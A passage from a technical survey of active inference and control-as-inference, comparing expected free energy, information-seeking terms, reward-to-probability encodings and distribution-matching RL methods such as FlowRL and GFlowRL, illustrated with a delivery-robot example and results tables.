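Raising β increases the weight of expected utility and leaves the weight of entropy unchanged. With n possible outcomes, the entropy is at most ln n. If the best action beats every other by at least δ in expected utility, any β above (ln n)/δ guarantees that the agent takes the best action. In the example, this bound is (ln 3)/0.1, or about 11, although a β of 6.88 is already enough.

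As β approaches infinity, p̃ concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in this limit, any sequence of actions that minimizes the KL divergence also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences have the same expected reward, the agent chooses one with the highest entropy of future states. The limit applies to the ranking of actions rather than their scores. If p̃ put probability 1 on the good outcome, the safe action and the gamble would both have infinite divergence, so the agent couldn't compare them.

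An agent that chooses the fixed sequence of actions with the highest expected reward might still do better by reacting to events. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected future reward from any state at any time. Da Costa and colleagues show that, in the limit, the standard active inference scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further, because the scheme scores each fixed sequence separately.

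Suppose the delivery robot can take a lane that always gives a reward of 0.6, or drive to a roundabout with two exits. A barrier closes one exit at random, and the robot can see which when it arrives. The open exit gives a reward of 1 and the closed one gives 0. A robot that reacts to the barrier always gets 1 at the roundabout. But in a fixed sequence of actions the exit is chosen in advance, so every sequence that starts with the roundabout has an expected reward of 0.5. For large β, a robot following the standard scheme therefore takes the lane.

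A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, avoids this mistake. It works backwards from the last step, scoring each action by its immediate KL divergence plus the expected score of the best action in the next state. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β approaches infinity, this scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps, and that it too breaks ties in favour of higher entropy. The proofs assume the agent knows the transition probabilities. At a finite β, the scheme exactly maximizes the expected sum of the utilities that include surprise, but it may not maximize the original reward.

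### Matching rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model to maximize reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. This tends to concentrate the model's responses on a few ways of solving each problem. The concentration doesn't lower expected reward, because all correct answers earn the same reward, but matching a preferred distribution favours keeping several of them.

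Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *FlowRL*. Their target gives a response y a probability of π₀(y) · exp(βr(y))/Z, where π₀ is the original model and β = 15. For each sampled response, training reduces the square of

ln Z + ln π(y) − βr(y) − ln π₀(y)

which is zero for every response exactly when the model matches the target. Nobody can add up the exponentials for all possible texts, so a small extra network learns to estimate ln Z.

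A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% accuracy on six maths benchmarks when trained with FlowRL, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, two standard reward-maximizing methods. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. However, PPO did better than FlowRL on the 2024 AIME competition, and both PPO and GRPO did better on the 2023 AMC.

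In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simplified the method. They first replaced the learned estimate of ln Z with random noise and found that accuracy didn't fall, which makes sense because ln Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so on average it doesn't change which responses the training favours. But both the noise and the badly trained network that estimated ln Z make the updates erratic. GFlowRL instead estimates ln Z from the group of sampled responses and limits the effect of outliers. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another language model rated diversity from 1 to 5.

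| Training method | Average maths accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random noise for ln Z | 36.2% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

On a 235-billion-parameter model, FlowRL failed to converge, while GFlowRL reached 83.4% and GRPO 82.4%. Liu and colleagues trained GFlowRL for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

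It is less clear how much of the gain comes from matching the target. Without the limit on outliers, GFlowRL's accuracy on the smaller model fell to 37.0%. Both methods divide the log probabilities of a response by its length to stop long responses from dominating. For responses of equal length L, this has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by L. With β = 15 and 1,000 tokens, the effective β is 15,000, so a model that matched the target perfectly would almost never give a lower-reward response. It would be close to a reward maximizer that chooses among tied best answers in the same proportions as the original model.

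Other methods change the target or how they train the model to match it. Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, match a distribution based on each response's advantage (how much better it is than average) and report gains in accuracy and diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps GRPO and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the model's distribution and a reward-based target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in long training runs to a target that deteriorates as variance accumulates.

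In *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses the target directly. The model solved maths problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and wrote programs in five programming languages. One reward for a response in language z is ln p̃(z) − ln q(z), where q(z) is that language's current share of the responses. This is the local utility from before, recalculated for every group of samples and combined with a reward for correctness.

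The model initially used the languages about equally. When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded only correctness, it shifted towards Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on another and Python for programming. When the target was an even mix, the matching rewards kept the shares close to equal. Across the targets and rewards they tried, accuracy was typically 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than when they rewarded only correctness. Part of the loss may come from the targets, since one excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest programming languages.

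Some runs still almost lost a language that the target included. In theory, the local utility of a language grows without limit as its share approaches zero, but the model gets this higher reward only when it produces a response in that language. If every response in a group is in the same language, they all get the same matching reward. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so it then has no difference in matching reward to learn from.

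## Can the information-seeking term of active inference be rewritten as expected utility?

The information-seeking term can be written as expected utility only if utility may depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on states and outcomes. The term rewards an agent for learning about a hidden state, whether or not the knowledge is useful. An agent that maximizes expected utility over states and outcomes alone seeks information only to make better decisions.

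### The value of information

In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of a piece of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to have it. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses this definition to compare active inference with ordinary reward maximization.

Suppose the delivery robot gives probability 0.7 to being at the first junction, where it should turn left, and 0.3 to being at the second, where it should turn right. A wrong turn adds 5 minutes. If the robot has to choose now, it turns left and loses 1.5 minutes on average. If it could read a legible sign first, it would lose nothing, so the sign is worth 1.5 minutes. If a wrong turn added only half a minute, the sign would be worth 0.15 minutes, and if both junctions required a left turn, it would be worth nothing. The expected information gain is 0.61 nats in all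 three cases.

Free information never lowers the expected reward of an expected-utility maximizer. Let b be the probability of being at the first junction. The expected loss from choosing now is 5 minutes times the smaller of b and 1 − b, so the best expected reward is −2.5 at b = 0.5 and rises in a straight line to 0 on either side. This V shape is convex, so the average of its values at several beliefs is never below its value at the average belief. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several new beliefs, whose average is the current one. Expected reward therefore rises or stays the same. In problems with many steps, the optimal value is also a convex function of the belief.

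### Paying for a useless bit

Suppose a fair coin lies under a box beside the road. Looking at it takes half a minute, and the result doesn't affect the delivery or anything else the robot wants. A robot that maximizes expected utility would therefore drive past without looking.

An active inference robot has the same preference for seeing heads, tails or no coin, so looking lowers its expected log preference only through the delay, by 0.5β. Looking also gains it ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so it looks whenever β is below 1.39. In general, the robot would give up as much as (ln 2)/β in utility for one bit that is irrelevant to its preferences, the same amount that a distribution matcher would give up for a fair coin flip.

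No utility function over states and outcomes can represent this, because expected utility is linear in the agent's probabilities and information gain is not. If the robot already knows whether the coin shows heads or tails, looking gives it no information, so, ignoring the delay, looking and driving on must have the same utility in either case. If it thinks heads and tails equally likely, the expected utility of each action is the average over these two cases, so the robot should still be indifferent. But the epistemic term favours looking by ln 2.

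### Planning with and without future observations

When an agent can't see the state, we can treat its belief as the state and plan over beliefs instead. The result is a belief MDP. For the best possible agent, which Wei calls Bayes-optimal, the reward of a belief is the average reward over the states, and the next belief follows from the next observation by Bayes' rule. Wei puts the standard form of expected free energy into the same framework, with a different reward and a different next belief:

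R(b, a) = E[ln p̃(o′)] + I(b, a)

b′(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here o′ is the next observation and I(b, a) is the expected information gain. The second formula predicts the next state without using the observation, so the agent is rewarded for the information it expects to gain but plans as if it would never use that information.

Wei proves that this reward is concave in the belief, because it consists of linear terms and the entropy of the predicted observations, which is concave. For example, suppose the sign stands on the robot's route, so reading it takes no extra time. With β = 1, an unsure robot gets 0.61 for reading the sign. If someone had told it the junction before it began planning, it would get 0, because it would learn nothing from the sign. Free information can therefore lower the agent's score, which can't happen to an expected-utility maximizer.

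The effect of the epistemic term depends on whether the planner already anticipates its observations. Suppose reading the sign requires a half-minute detour. The table shows how much better or worse each planner scores the detour than an immediate left turn. It uses β = 1 and counts only what the robot learns from the sign, not from the turn itself.

| Planner | Wrong turn costs 5 minutes | Wrong turn costs 0.5 minutes |
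|---|---|---|
| Ignores future observations | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Ignores them, with information gain added | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Anticipates them | +1.00 | −0.35 |
| Anticipates them, with information gain added | +1.61 | +0.26 |

The planner that anticipates observations and maximizes expected reward takes the detour only when a wrong turn would waste a lot of time. The planner that ignores observations expects to turn left whatever the sign shows, so it treats the detour as lost time. Adding information gain makes up for the missing benefit, so this planner chooses correctly when a wrong turn wastes 5 minutes. But the added term is just as large when the sign is hardly worth reading, so no value of β gives the right choice in both cases.

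A planner that anticipates its observations already counts the benefit of reading the sign. Adding an information-gain term counts that benefit twice, so the robot makes a pointless detour when a wrong turn would do little harm. Raising β above 1.75 corrects this. Wei similarly argues that sophisticated inference, which also plans with future observations, would be exactly Bayes-optimal without the information-gain term but may collect too much information with it unless β is high enough.

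Wei also bounds how much reward the term can save a planner that ignores future observations. The planner still receives observations and updates its beliefs as it acts. Its regret is the expected discounted reward it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. Without the term, the regret is at most D + B, where

B = (C + 1) · γ · R_max · ε/(1 − γ)²

and with the term it is at most D + B − (C + 1) · ε/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and ε is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. C limits how much more often the planner reaches any belief and action than the optimal policy does, and D covers its other errors. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the term removes about 1% of B.

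A lower upper bound on regret doesn't prove that regret is lower, and the theorem rests on strong assumptions. On average, an observation must raise the optimal agent's reward by at least as much as it lowers the information left to gain. The planner with the term must also be at least as close to the optimal policy, by one measure, as the planner without it, which assumes part of what we would like to know. Every step must also offer at least 2 nats of information. A yes-or-no observation carries at most 0.69 nats, so this excludes the robot's sign and any problem with fewer than eight possible observations. It also excludes long problems in which the hidden state never changes, because the agent would run out of things to learn. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative.

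### Utility that depends on beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is one in which the agent can't see the state directly. In a ρ-POMDP, which Araya-López and colleagues introduced in 2010, rewards may also depend on the agent's belief. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that expected free energy is the utility function of such a problem. They begin with tasks in which an agent pays for observations and then commits to a final choice:

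V(observe) = −c + I(b) + E[V*(b′)]

V(commit) = E[r]

Here c is the cost of the observation and V*(b′) is the value of the best action at the next belief. This is the recursive form of expected free energy with its sign reversed. The result extends to tasks in which the agent also moves, as long as moving and observing leave the hidden state unchanged. Under their classification, a CT scan meets this condition but a biopsy doesn't.

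The epistemic term can be written as an expected utility if the agent assigns utility to changes in its own beliefs, which again widens the outcome space. This is compatible with *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), which argues that no value function of states alone can account for information-seeking. However, an ordinary reward maximizer in a POMDP also needs a value function of beliefs. It differs from an active inference agent in that its rewards depend only on states and actions.

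Cooper and Velasquez tested agents that multiply the information gain by a weight w. A weight of 1 gives expected free energy, and a weight of 0 gives planning for reward alone. In most of their tasks, the agent runs noisy tests, which reduce its reward, before making a choice. In Tiger, it listens at two doors before opening one, and a wrong choice reduces its reward by 100. In Diagnosis it picks tests before naming one of four conditions, in Bandit it inspects four options before taking one, and in Tileworld it scans a grid for a hidden target. In RockSample a rover checks and collects rocks, and in Inspection the agent finds faulty components. The Testbed has only two states, with rewards of 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives average rewards.

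| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.40 (w = 50) |
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 | 5.19 (w = 20) |
| Diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 (w = 100) |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (w = 100) |
| Tileworld, 36 cells | −21.47 | −21.13 | −24.31 (w = 100) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (w = 5) |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (w = 5) |
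| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (w = 5) |

If the agents could plan to the end of the task, w = 0 would earn the highest expected reward by definition. Any gain from information-seeking must therefore come from the agents' limited foresight. In a Tileworld with 64 cells, an agent that looked two steps ahead found the target 2.5% of the time with w = 0 and 66.5% of the time with w = 1. One noisy scan barely narrows down the target's location among 64 cells, so the benefit of scanning doesn't show up within two steps.

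A mistake on the Testbed reduces reward only slightly, and the agent with w = 1 gathered too much information. It ran 5.55 tests on average, compared with 3.22 for w = 0. It chose correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%, but the extra tests reduced its reward by more than the extra accuracy increased it. Cooper and Velasquez chose the larger weight on the first five tasks to maximize the success rate, so we can't infer from its low reward how well a weight tuned for reward would do.

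### Is the weight fixed at 1?

Cooper and Velasquez argue that designers don't need to tune w, because expected free energy measures both of its terms in nats. But rewards start out in minutes, points or money, and they only become nats when we multiply them by β. Since

βr + I = β · (r + I/β)

the weight on information is 1/β. Cooper and Velasquez insert the rewards directly, which amounts to choosing β = 1.

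The robot example shows that this choice affects behavior. With rewards in minutes and w = 1, the planner that anticipates observations took the pointless detour, because −0.5 + 0.61 is greater than −0.15. With the same rewards in seconds, the detour scores −30 + 0.61 and the immediate turn scores −9, so the robot turns at once. An expected-utility maximizer would make the same choice in either unit. Similarly, multiplying all the Testbed's rewards and costs by 10 would make a weight of 1 act as a weight of 0.1 did before, which would reduce the excess testing.

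Cooper and Velasquez report that on their own tasks, any weight w between 0.5 and 2 on the information-seeking term earned almost the same reward. But when they generated 100 two-state problems at random, w = 1 came close to the best reward in only 9% of them with one step of lookahead, 22% with two and 32% with three. They also give the equivalent weight for information in bits as 1.44, but it should be ln 2, or 0.69, because a bit is 0.69 nats.

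### Learning an unknown environment

The precision β thus sets the exchange rate between information and utility, with one nat worth 1/β in utility. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, point out that the core theory doesn't specify this rate. They prove that no fixed rate is good enough for an agent that has to learn how its environment behaves.

Regret here is the total loss over K episodes relative to an agent that knows the environment from the start. If regret is linear in K, the average loss per episode never falls to zero. The information the agent seeks is about the transition probabilities and is called novelty in active inference.

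Novelty shrinks too fast compared with the likely error in the agent's estimates. After n tosses of a fair coin, an estimate of the probability of heads is typically off by about 0.5/√n, while the next toss provides about 1/(2n) nats of information about that probability. After 100 tosses, the error is about 0.05 and the information about 0.005 nats. After 10,000, the error is about 0.005 and the information about 0.00005 nats. Suppose the best action gives poor results the first few times. A bonus as large as the likely error would lead the agent to try it again, but novelty soon becomes too small to do so. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action then abandons the best one and never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

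Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states and two actions in which this happens with probability at least 1/24, however large the fixed weight on novelty is. To avoid this linear regret, β would have to fall roughly in proportion to 1/√K. Choosing actions by a softmax doesn't help, because at a fixed β the agent keeps taking worse actions with some minimum probability.

Taking the square root of novelty fixes this, because the square root shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error. The calibrated agent multiplies this square root by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. Its regret then grows as the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. Bayes-UCBVI, an existing algorithm whose bonus comes from uncertainty about the value of an action, still has a better guarantee. The calibrated agent explores to learn the whole distribution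 of next states, although only their average value matters for its choice. With a fixed reward function, information gain therefore harms the agent before calibration and gives it no advantage afterwards.

The result changes if someone chooses the reward function after seeing the agent's data. For example, a dispatcher might read the robot's records and pick customers on streets where its past trips happened to be unusually slow. The robot would then underestimate the rewards it needs to know. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable only for goals fixed in advance, so its regret here can grow almost linearly, in proportion to K/ln K. Novelty doesn't depend on the rewards, so a bonus based on its square root covers the errors for every reward function at once, and the calibrated agent's regret still grows only with √K.

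In the hardest environments with S states, this protection raises regret to about √S times what it is with a fixed goal, and no agent that ignores what past goals reveal about the environment can avoid this increase. Kandemir and Çelikok add that older exploration methods that ignore rewards offer the same protection. Their comparison with Bayes-UCBVI changes both the agent's prior and its bonus.

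The calibrated agent drops the part of the epistemic term that concerns the state. When observations reveal the state, this part is the same entropy that distribution matching rewards, and it doesn't disappear with learning. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, at a fixed β, it can cause linear regret even when the agent knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

### Where does the term come from?

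Cooper and Velasquez justify their fixed weight by claiming that both terms come from a single variational principle. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley had questioned that origin in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). According to Cooper and Velasquez, the 2021 paper showed that simply extending variational free energy into the future doesn't produce exploration, and proposed a different objective.

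A short calculation shows where the information-seeking enters. Let p̃(o, s) be a preference distribution over observations and states together. Applied to a future step, variational free energy and expected free energy are

F = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The difference F − G is the expected information gain, E[ln q(s | o) − ln q(s)]. If p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) · q(s | o), then F is the negative expected log preference, −E[ln p̃(o)]. All the information-seeking in G therefore comes from using the agent's belief before the observation, q(s), where F uses its belief afterwards, q(s | o).

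In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) reply by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These priors give extra probability to plans with varied future states, to states with predictable observations, and to observations that are informative about unknown parameters. Minimizing the variational free energy of this larger model then minimizes expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs, so planning with expected free energy can be a form of variational inference. But the priors already contain the preference for information, so the derivation doesn't explain why an agent should have it.

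Friston and colleagues instead derive the formula from the path integral formulation of the free energy principle, which starts from physics. Wei notes that this derivation assumes future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that it is still unknown whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

### Information-seeking as entropy terms

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) rewrites the epistemic priors as a few entropy terms. It starts from the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over future trajectories and a model that combines the environment with the agent's preferences. Minimizing this divergence alone amounts to exact conditioning. Adding the planning correction removes the reward for random action, and adding further terms gives expected free energy. Because the agent minimizes the total, entropy is penalized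 when its term has a plus sign and rewarded when it has a minus sign.

| Method | Added terms | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | none | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | H(action) | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | H(action) − H(next state) | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full expected free energy | H(action) − H(next state) + 2H(observation, θ known) − H(observation) | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

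The entropies of actions and next states are conditional on what came before, and those of observations are conditional on the current state. θ stands for the unknown parameters, such as the layout of a grid. One of the two H(observation, θ known) terms penalizes ambiguity. The other combines with −H(observation) to reward novelty, the expected information gain about θ. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) contains an earlier version of the table, in which active inference corresponds to −H(next state) + H(observation, θ known), without the planning correction or the reward for novelty.

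Nuijten and colleagues describe cross-entropy planning as maximizing expected reward, which is true if the agent's predictions use the environment's real transition probabilities. If the agent can also adjust the transition probabilities in its predictions, the objective is still the optimistic one that favours gambles.

The results in the table are averages over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid hidden holes and can switch its sensors to a nearly exact mode for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, it can check rocks from a distance, collect them, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan sharpens only one reading. An older algorithm that rewards low ambiguity but not novelty did as well as the full method in Frozen Lake, with 95.6% success, because the sensor mode permanently reduces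 ambiguity. It earned only 1.00 in RockSample and succeeded 5.0% of the time in Wumpus World, where a check or scan is useful for what it reveals about the layout.

In RockSample, the agent went straight to the exit under every method except the full one, because collecting an unchecked rock has a negative expected reward. But all of these methods hold the agent's beliefs about θ fixed while planning, so they don't account for how a reading would change its later choices. The full method's reward of 4.01 shows that checking rocks yields a net gain in reward. An expected-utility maximizer that anticipated its observations would therefore also check rocks, even without a reward for novelty.

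## Which utility functions can be written as probabilities?

If there are finitely many outcomes and their utilities are finite, we can turn any utility function into probabilities and back. This becomes harder when we don't know the maximum reward, or when there are infinitely many outcomes. Control as inference often requires subtracting a constant from every reward, which can reverse an agent's choice if some episodes last longer than others.

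### The upper bound

With β = 1, a step with a reward of 1 would have an optimality likelihood of exp(1), or 2.72, and the probability that it was not optimal would be −1.72. Designers avoid this by subtracting the largest possible reward c:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(β(r(s, a) − c))

*Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) builds this subtraction into its definition of optimality, so the best step has a likelihood of 1. A larger c would also work, because it only multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, but a smaller c would give the best step a likelihood above 1. The rewards must therefore have a maximum, and the designer must know that maximum or a number above it.

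Some algorithms assign an optimality likelihood to the long-run value of a state, and the constant they need, C, is the highest value that any state can have. The same paper observes that this number is generally unknown. An agent that only conditions on success can do without it, since Bayes' rule divides one likelihood by another and the constant cancels. The constant matters if the agent also learns from the probability of not being optimal. Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*, trains an agent to imitate an optimal policy and avoid a non-optimal one. Let V be the estimated value of a state and Q the estimate once the agent has seen the result of its action. The updates are proportional to

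(Q − V) + (1/β) · ln [(1 − p_V)/(1 − p_Q)]

where p_V = exp(β(V − C)), and p_Q is the same with Q in place of V. Without C, the agent can't compute the second term. Kobayashi removes it by letting β approach infinity, which leaves the standard update of reinforcement learning, Q − V.

Kobayashi also reverses the order of the distributions in the KL divergence behind the update. C then cancels, and the update is proportional to exp(β(Q − V)) − 1. With β = 1, a result 1 better than expected raises the estimate by 1.72, while a result 1 worse lowers it by only 0.63. The average update is zero when V equals (1/β) · ln E[exp(βQ)], which is the certainty equivalent of an agent that conditions on success. For the gamble between the good and bad outcomes, the estimate would settle at 1.35 instead of the expected utility of 0.9, so avoiding the unknown constant this way makes the agent risk-seeking.

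*Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the second term by splitting every reward into a positive part and a negative part and learning a separate value function for each. Negative rewards can't exceed zero, so their upper bound is known. For positive rewards, which can't fall below zero, the paper makes the probability of *not* being optimal exponential instead, which requires only a lower bound.

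For small β, the second term depends on the ratio between the old and new distances from the bound. The term is about 0.69 (ln 2) when the estimate for punishments improves from −1 to −0.5, but only about 0.05 when it improves from −10 to −9.5. Takahashi and colleagues compare this to the Weber-Fechner law of perception, which says that people notice a change in relation to the strength of the original stimulus. They tested the method on a real robot hand that had to rotate a valve half a turn, and it succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 for the standard update. These attempts came from only five trained policies per method, so the difference could be due to chance.

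### Other encodings

Levine avoids the bound by replacing the likelihood with a potential, exp(βr), which may be any positive number. This works because the agent always conditions on O = 1 and never uses the probability of O = 0. Normalizing the potentials over all trajectories gives the same distribution as before. However, a potential can exceed 1 and so can't always be a probability, which means we can no longer picture the distribution as random runs filtered by coin tosses.

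Another solution is to replace the exponential. Kobayashi points out that any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 could serve as an optimality likelihood. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−βr)), which accepts rewards of any size. We then recover the reward by taking the log odds, ln [p/(1 − p)], instead of the logarithm.

With a sigmoid, however, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choices. With β = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give likelihoods of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The safe action then has a success probability of 0.73 and the gamble 0.67. If we first subtract 2 from each reward, the likelihoods are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, and the gamble has the higher success probability, at 0.29 compared with 0.27. The sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, which makes the agent risk-seeking about negative rewards and risk-averse about positive ones.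 A designer who uses a sigmoid therefore has to decide which outcomes get a reward of zero.

The way reward is divided between steps matters too. The probability that two steps both succeed is 0.53 if each has a reward of 1, but 0.44 if one has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 0. The agent therefore prefers the even split, although the total reward is the same.

The table compares these encodings with the linear one for a single choice.

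| Encoding | Bounds the designer must know | How to recover the reward | Can adding a constant to every reward change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential likelihood | upper | logarithm | no |
| Potential | none | logarithm | no |
| Sigmoid likelihood | none | log odds | yes |
| Linear likelihood | upper and lower | rescaling | no |

### Exploring under two kinds of noise

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) compares the exponential and the sigmoid on an exploration problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among options whose hidden values drift over time, and each reward is the chosen option's value plus random noise. Drift and noise both make the agent less certain about an option, but they should affect exploration in opposite ways. Faster drift makes a new observation more useful because old ones go out of date, while more noise makes each observation less informative. Piray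 proves this for an agent that chooses between one option and a fixed reward. For a given level of current uncertainty, the ideal bonus for exploring never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases.

With an exponential likelihood and β = 1, an option with hidden value x and noise variance s has an average likelihood of exp(x + s/2) at the first step. The noise multiplies the likelihood of every possible x by the same factor, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The agent ends up scoring each option by

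m + Σ/(1 − γ)

where m is its estimate of the hidden value, Σ is the variance of that estimate and γ is the discount factor. The bonus depends on how uncertain the agent is but not on why.

With a sigmoid, noise brings the average likelihoods of good and bad options closer together. An option with x = 2 has an average likelihood of 0.88 without noise and about 0.72 with a noise variance of 9, while an option with x = 0 stays at 0.50. The bonus that Piray derives from the sigmoid therefore shrinks as noise increases.

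The table shows the average regret over 1,000 simulations with four options, 200 steps and γ = 0.95. The third row uses a standard exploration method whose bonus is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's estimate, with the best of four settings for each column.

| Agent | Noise and drift differ between options | Only noise differs | Only drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential likelihood | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
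| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Standard-deviation bonus | 41.4 | 78.6 | 104.7 |
| Sigmoid likelihood | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The exponential agent did much worse than one that never explored. Some of its likelihoods exceed the upper bound of 1, but this did not cause the failure, because subtracting a constant from the rewards would correct it without changing the agent's scores relative to each other. Piray's explanation, that the bonus ignores the source of the uncertainty, can account for only a small part of the gap. The standard-deviation bonus ignores the source too, and it came close to the sigmoid in every column.

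The size of the bonus probably matters more. A variance of 10 adds 200 to an option's score under the exponential and at most 2.5 under the sigmoid. Piray kept β at 1, and a lower β would shrink the exponential bonus in proportion. With β close to zero, the agent would behave like the one that never explores, so tuning β should at least bring its performance level with the second row. The experiment still shows that two encodings of the same rewards can lead to very different behaviour at the same β.

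### Episodes of different lengths

Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers an episode's total reward by that constant times the number of steps. If all episodes have the same length, their ranking stays the same. Rawat states more generally that we can shift any bounded reward to make it non-positive without changing the optimal policy. But the shift can change the optimal policy when the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts.

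Suppose an agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, or leave, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Staying is better because its total reward is 10, compared with 3 for leaving. The largest reward is 3, so control as inference subtracts 3 from every reward. After the subtraction, leaving gives 0 and staying gives 10 × (−2) = −20, so the agent leaves.

If each step is a biased coin toss, an agent that stays must succeed on ten tosses, each with probability exp(−2), while an agent that leaves needs only one, which is certain to succeed. After the subtraction, every extra step adds a chance of failure. Summing ln p̃ over plans of different lengths similarly penalizes long plans.

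We can fix this by making the episodes equally long. We add nine steps after the agent leaves, each with an original reward of 0, and subtract 3 from these as well. Leaving now gives 0 + 9 × (−3) = −27 and staying gives −20, which restores the original gap of 7. With potentials, we don't have to pad the episodes here because we can use the unshifted totals of 10 and 3.

The same problem can arise when a program learns rewards from people's preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines programs that learn a score for each state and action and then use it as a reward. Adding the same constant to every score fits the preferences equally well, so the preferences don't determine the constant. But when episodes vary in length, the constant can determine whether the agent gets more reward by ending the episode or by continuing it.

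The paper suggests adding endless steps with a reward of 0 after each episode. Zero then always means the reward for a step after the task is over. An agent that takes the action with the highest score in each state doesn't need this fix, because the constant raises the scores of all its actions equally.

### Discounting as termination

With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Levine treats this as a chance that the episode will stop. After each step, whatever the agent did, the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise enters an absorbing state, where it remains forever with a reward of zero. The agent then receives the reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so its expected total without discounting equals the discounted total in the original environment. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step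 has a discounted total of 10 in the original environment, and its episodes in the modified one last 10 steps on average.

Toussaint and Storkey's average over episodes of every length, in which only the last reward counts, discounts rewards in the same way. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies their idea in continuous time, where the length T has density −ln(γ) · γᵀ. (The paper omits the minus sign, without which the density would be negative.)

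*On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) uses a mixture of this kind for tasks where the agent must reach a goal at the lowest total cost. The mixture makes all episode lengths equally likely, so later costs count as much as earlier ones. No probability distribution can do this if episodes can be arbitrarily long, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

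Episode lengths now vary at random, but if the chance of stopping is always the same, subtracting a constant c from the reward at each step still doesn't change which policy maximizes expected reward. Episodes have the same expected length, 1/(1 − γ), under every policy, so every policy's expected reward falls by c/(1 − γ).

This no longer holds if the chance of stopping depends on the state. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 a minute on a smooth street, where it has a 90% chance of surviving each minute, and 3 a minute on a rough street, where that chance is 50%. It lasts 10 minutes on average on the smooth street and 2 on the rough one, so its expected totals are 10 and 6, and it prefers the smooth street. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the totals to −20 and 0, so the robot now prefers the rough street.

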